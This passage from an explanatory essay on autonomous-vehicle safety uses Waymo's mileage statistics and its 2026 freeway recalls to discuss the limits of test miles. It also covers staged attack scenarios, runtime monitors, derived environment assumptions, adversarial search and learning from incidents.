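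### What millions of miles can prove

Driving on real roads exposes a car to whatever turns up, whether or not it is on a list. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20/n ≈ 3/n*

A common benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a company needs

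*n = 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles*

without a single death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed for a bound of 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 578 million |

Waymo has reached roughly the first of these distances. It had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the exact figure as 271.3 million. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

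The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes, because they happen more often. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people usually report to the police. These results are good reasons to think the cars handle ordinary city traffic well.

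Waymo's comparison doesn't settle the question of unlisted scenarios. It covers only city streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, also warned in Sataua's article that the software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, it would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged version of the software.

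A very long test can also miss a rare scenario. If a dangerous situation arises once in a billion miles on average, there is a 76% chance that it never occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo's fleet would encounter it about once every five years, and more often as the fleet grew.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event is of a new type as roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. If 20 of 1,000 incidents were each the only one of their type, about 2% of future incidents should be new. But the estimate depends on how somebody sorts the incidents, because there is no objective line between known and unknown scenarios. If every lane closure counts as the same type, few incidents will be new, but if every arrangement of cones is a separate type, nearly all of them will be.

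### Why mileage does not bound attacks

Mileage statistics treat scenarios as random draws from traffic, but an attacker chooses one. Let *p(s)* be the number of times per mile that scenario *s* occurs by chance, and *h(s)* the probability that it kills somebody. The two risks are

*Deaths per mile in ordinary traffic = the sum of p(s)h(s) over all scenarios*

*Chance of a death in a staged attack = the largest h(s) among the scenarios the attacker can stage*

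Suppose a particular combination of shadow, sign and road marking always causes a fatal crash but arises by chance only once in 10 billion miles. It adds 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 1% of the benchmark, and a test of 275 million miles would probably not include it. But an attacker who discovers the combination can reproduce it in front of a chosen car and make the crash certain.

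A fleet's miles may be free of attacks only because nobody tried. Before the San Francisco prank, for example, ordinary trips had given little indication of how 50 simultaneous orders would affect one street. Mileage still has some security value, because a weakness that often shows up by chance should appear in traffic data, where the company can find it before an attacker uses it.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

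On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

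Waymo attributed its cars' entering closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter writes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described them as "recurring incursions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The failures resemble unlisted scenarios if Waymo is right, but if the DMV is right, Waymo knew the scenario and its cars handled it badly.

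The history supports the DMV's view. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that in April 2024 a Waymo pulled into a coned-off area at a Highway 101 ramp, and human drivers and other robotaxis followed it. Six Waymos needed help to get out. The company had foreseen this type of situation by November 2025, when it opened freeway rides to passengers and one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

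The failures of 2026 also continued after several corrections. The April and May figures below come from the recall report Waymo filed, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). The later figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the detail about the 6 November change comes from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

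| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes or work zones | Latest correction beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | None reported |
| 18 May | 7 | Changes to improve awareness of closures |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update in June |
| 9 November | 3 | Narrower limits on freeway driving from 6 November |

In the April cases, the cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones in Phoenix. In May, seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall report attributes this to the software failing to recognise the work zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The software can rank two hazards wrongly only if both are already in its model, so a longer list of scenarios would not have prevented that error.

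Waymo's account has some merit. In May, the company said its cars safely handled construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). If that rate still applied in the autumn, the 11 later incidents would amount to about one in 36,000 encounters. However, the daily figure isn't limited to freeways, and the failure rate at closed freeway lanes, which is the relevant one here, could be far higher. The exact arrangements of cones and vehicles may also have been new, which would make them unlisted instances of a known type.

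All 13 incidents listed for April and May happened on three dates, and seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May. Because the cars share software, one closure that it misreads can cause the same error in each car that arrives until somebody keeps the rest away. Counting the 13 as independent events would overstate how many different conditions the company had learned about.

By November, this was mainly a foreseen scenario that Waymo had failed to fix, though some details were new. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for all 4,488 recalled vehicles.

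Other recalls also involve hazards that a designer would know about. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Tiền Phong reports that in another case, a car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop, then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, drove on and hit another vehicle. Such cases suggest that many failures come from mishandling known hazards, but they can't show that hazards nobody has thought of are rare, because a company can recall a car only for a defect that someone has recognised.

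### Limiting harm whatever the cause

One reply is to limit the consequences of a failure without trying to list its causes. For example, the rule that E slows to 8 metres per second beside every parked van protects the pedestrian whether another car's warning is missing because of a hacker, a broken radio or something no one has imagined.

Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways works in the same way, because it prevents every kind of freeway accident. The June software update was less general. It slowed a car that detected it might be in a construction zone, so it depended on the recognition that had already failed.

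This reply still needs a list of harms, because a designer who considers only collisions might choose a limit that makes other harms worse. Stopping reduces the harm from a collision but can increase the harm from a blocked road, as the blackout showed. Marko and colleagues also warn that very cautious cars can provoke other drivers into risky overtaking.

### Checking assumptions while driving

A car can also check whether the assumptions behind its safety analysis still hold. Marko and colleagues want automated vehicles to detect when they leave their ODD or meet a situation unlike those in their tests, switch to a safer reduced mode, and record what happened. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour.

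At the crossing, a monitor could check that other vehicles brake no harder than E assumes, or that the van is stationary. If the van starts to roll, the monitor only has to detect that a vehicle assumed to be stationary is moving, so a failed handbrake doesn't need to be on the list of scenarios.

But a monitor can check an assumption only if someone has stated it and E can measure it. If the monitor uses the same perception software as the planner, both may miss the same cones. An independent sensor or an up-to-date record of road closures would give the monitor a better chance of detecting what the planner missed.

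A more sensitive monitor also stops more cars by mistake. Waymo's fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026, so a monitor that wrongly stopped a car once every 10,000 miles would cause 55 false stops a day. An attacker could cause more of them, as with the other cautious rules described earlier.

### Deriving assumptions from the design

A designer can ask what must be true of the road for the car to work correctly, instead of asking what might happen there. In 2019, Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed automating this and called it introspective environment modelling. An algorithm analyses the system and derives assumptions about its environment. The system works correctly if these assumptions hold, and it can monitor them as it runs.

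Ideally, the assumption should be as weak as possible. If *P* is the safety property, the weakest sufficient assumption is the set

*W = {e : the system satisfies P in environment e}*

Any stronger assumption that still guarantees *P* is contained in *W*. Every environment outside *W* violates *P*, so the designer gets a description of every dangerous environment the model can express, without having to think of each one.

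For E, suppose *P* means stopping before a stationary obstacle in its path. If E detects the obstacle at distance *d*, the stopping-distance formula used earlier requires

*d ≥ vt + v²/2a*

If E can detect obstacles only from 12 metres, solving for the speed *v* with the same reaction time *t* (0.5 seconds) and braking *a* (5 metres per second squared) gives the highest safe speed:

*v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at = √(6.25 + 120) − 2.5 = 8.7 metres per second*

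The condition covers a fallen ladder or a sleeping dog as well as a pedestrian, so the designer doesn't need a list of obstacles. E can monitor the condition by checking how far ahead its sensors cover the road, and slow down when a parked van reduces that distance.

The method can't close the gap completely, because it derives *W* from a model of E and of the ways the world can affect it. If oil on the road limits E's braking to 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 10 metres per second is 30 metres, but a model that treats braking as fixed would not produce an assumption about grip. The condition above also wouldn't cover an obstacle that moves towards E or falls in front of it. E can't monitor the condition reliably if an attacker controls its sensors.

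Still, a designer probably knows E's brakes and sensors better than everything that might appear on a road, so this list should be easier to check. Seshia's original paper gives an approach only for a simplified version of the problem. A complete driving system with learned perception is much harder to handle, because nobody has a precise mathematical description of when its detector works.

### Searching for failures

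Adversarial search looks for scenarios that make the car fail. The tester defines a score, such as the smallest distance between E and the pedestrian, and a program varies the conditions to make that score worse. At the crossing, it might change the pedestrian's speed, the moment they step out and the length of the van. The search can find unlisted instances of a known type, as the searches for needless stops and deadlocks described earlier did.

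A failure found this way refutes a claim of safety, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may have settled on the worst case in one part of the space while a worse one lies elsewhere. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that these methods concentrate on moving road users and mostly need information about the system under test. They recommend combining them with methods that explore the whole space. This would help, but no program will test what happens when the van rolls unless someone has included the van's speed among the variables.

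For security, searching for scenarios that make the vehicles fail is more useful than accumulating test miles, because an attacker also chooses scenarios deliberately. The defender should search at least as thoroughly as a likely attacker would, and should vary messages and road signs as well as traffic. Even then, the attacker may try something that the defender's simulator can't represent.

### Learning from incidents

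The remaining reply is to accept that the first list will be incomplete and keep extending it. Marko and colleagues want cars to report unknown scenarios so that engineers can use them to test and improve the next version. Of the five replies, only this one can add a type of scenario no one had thought of, because cars can encounter it on the road. Marko and colleagues also warn that a fix can adversely affect functions that worked before, and so may require new certification.

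As with the freeway closures, adding school bus stops to the list of scenarios did not ensure that every car handled them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but moved on before its lights were off or its stop arm was back in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under investigation had happened after the company said the remedy was in place.

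Someone also has to notice and report the incident. IIHS says the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. A near miss may leave no crash report, even though it could reveal the same weakness as a crash.

This approach works best for failures that start small and recur, since a company can correct them before they cause much harm. It protects less well against an attacker who keeps a weakness secret until they can use it to stop the whole fleet, because the first incident may also be the largest.
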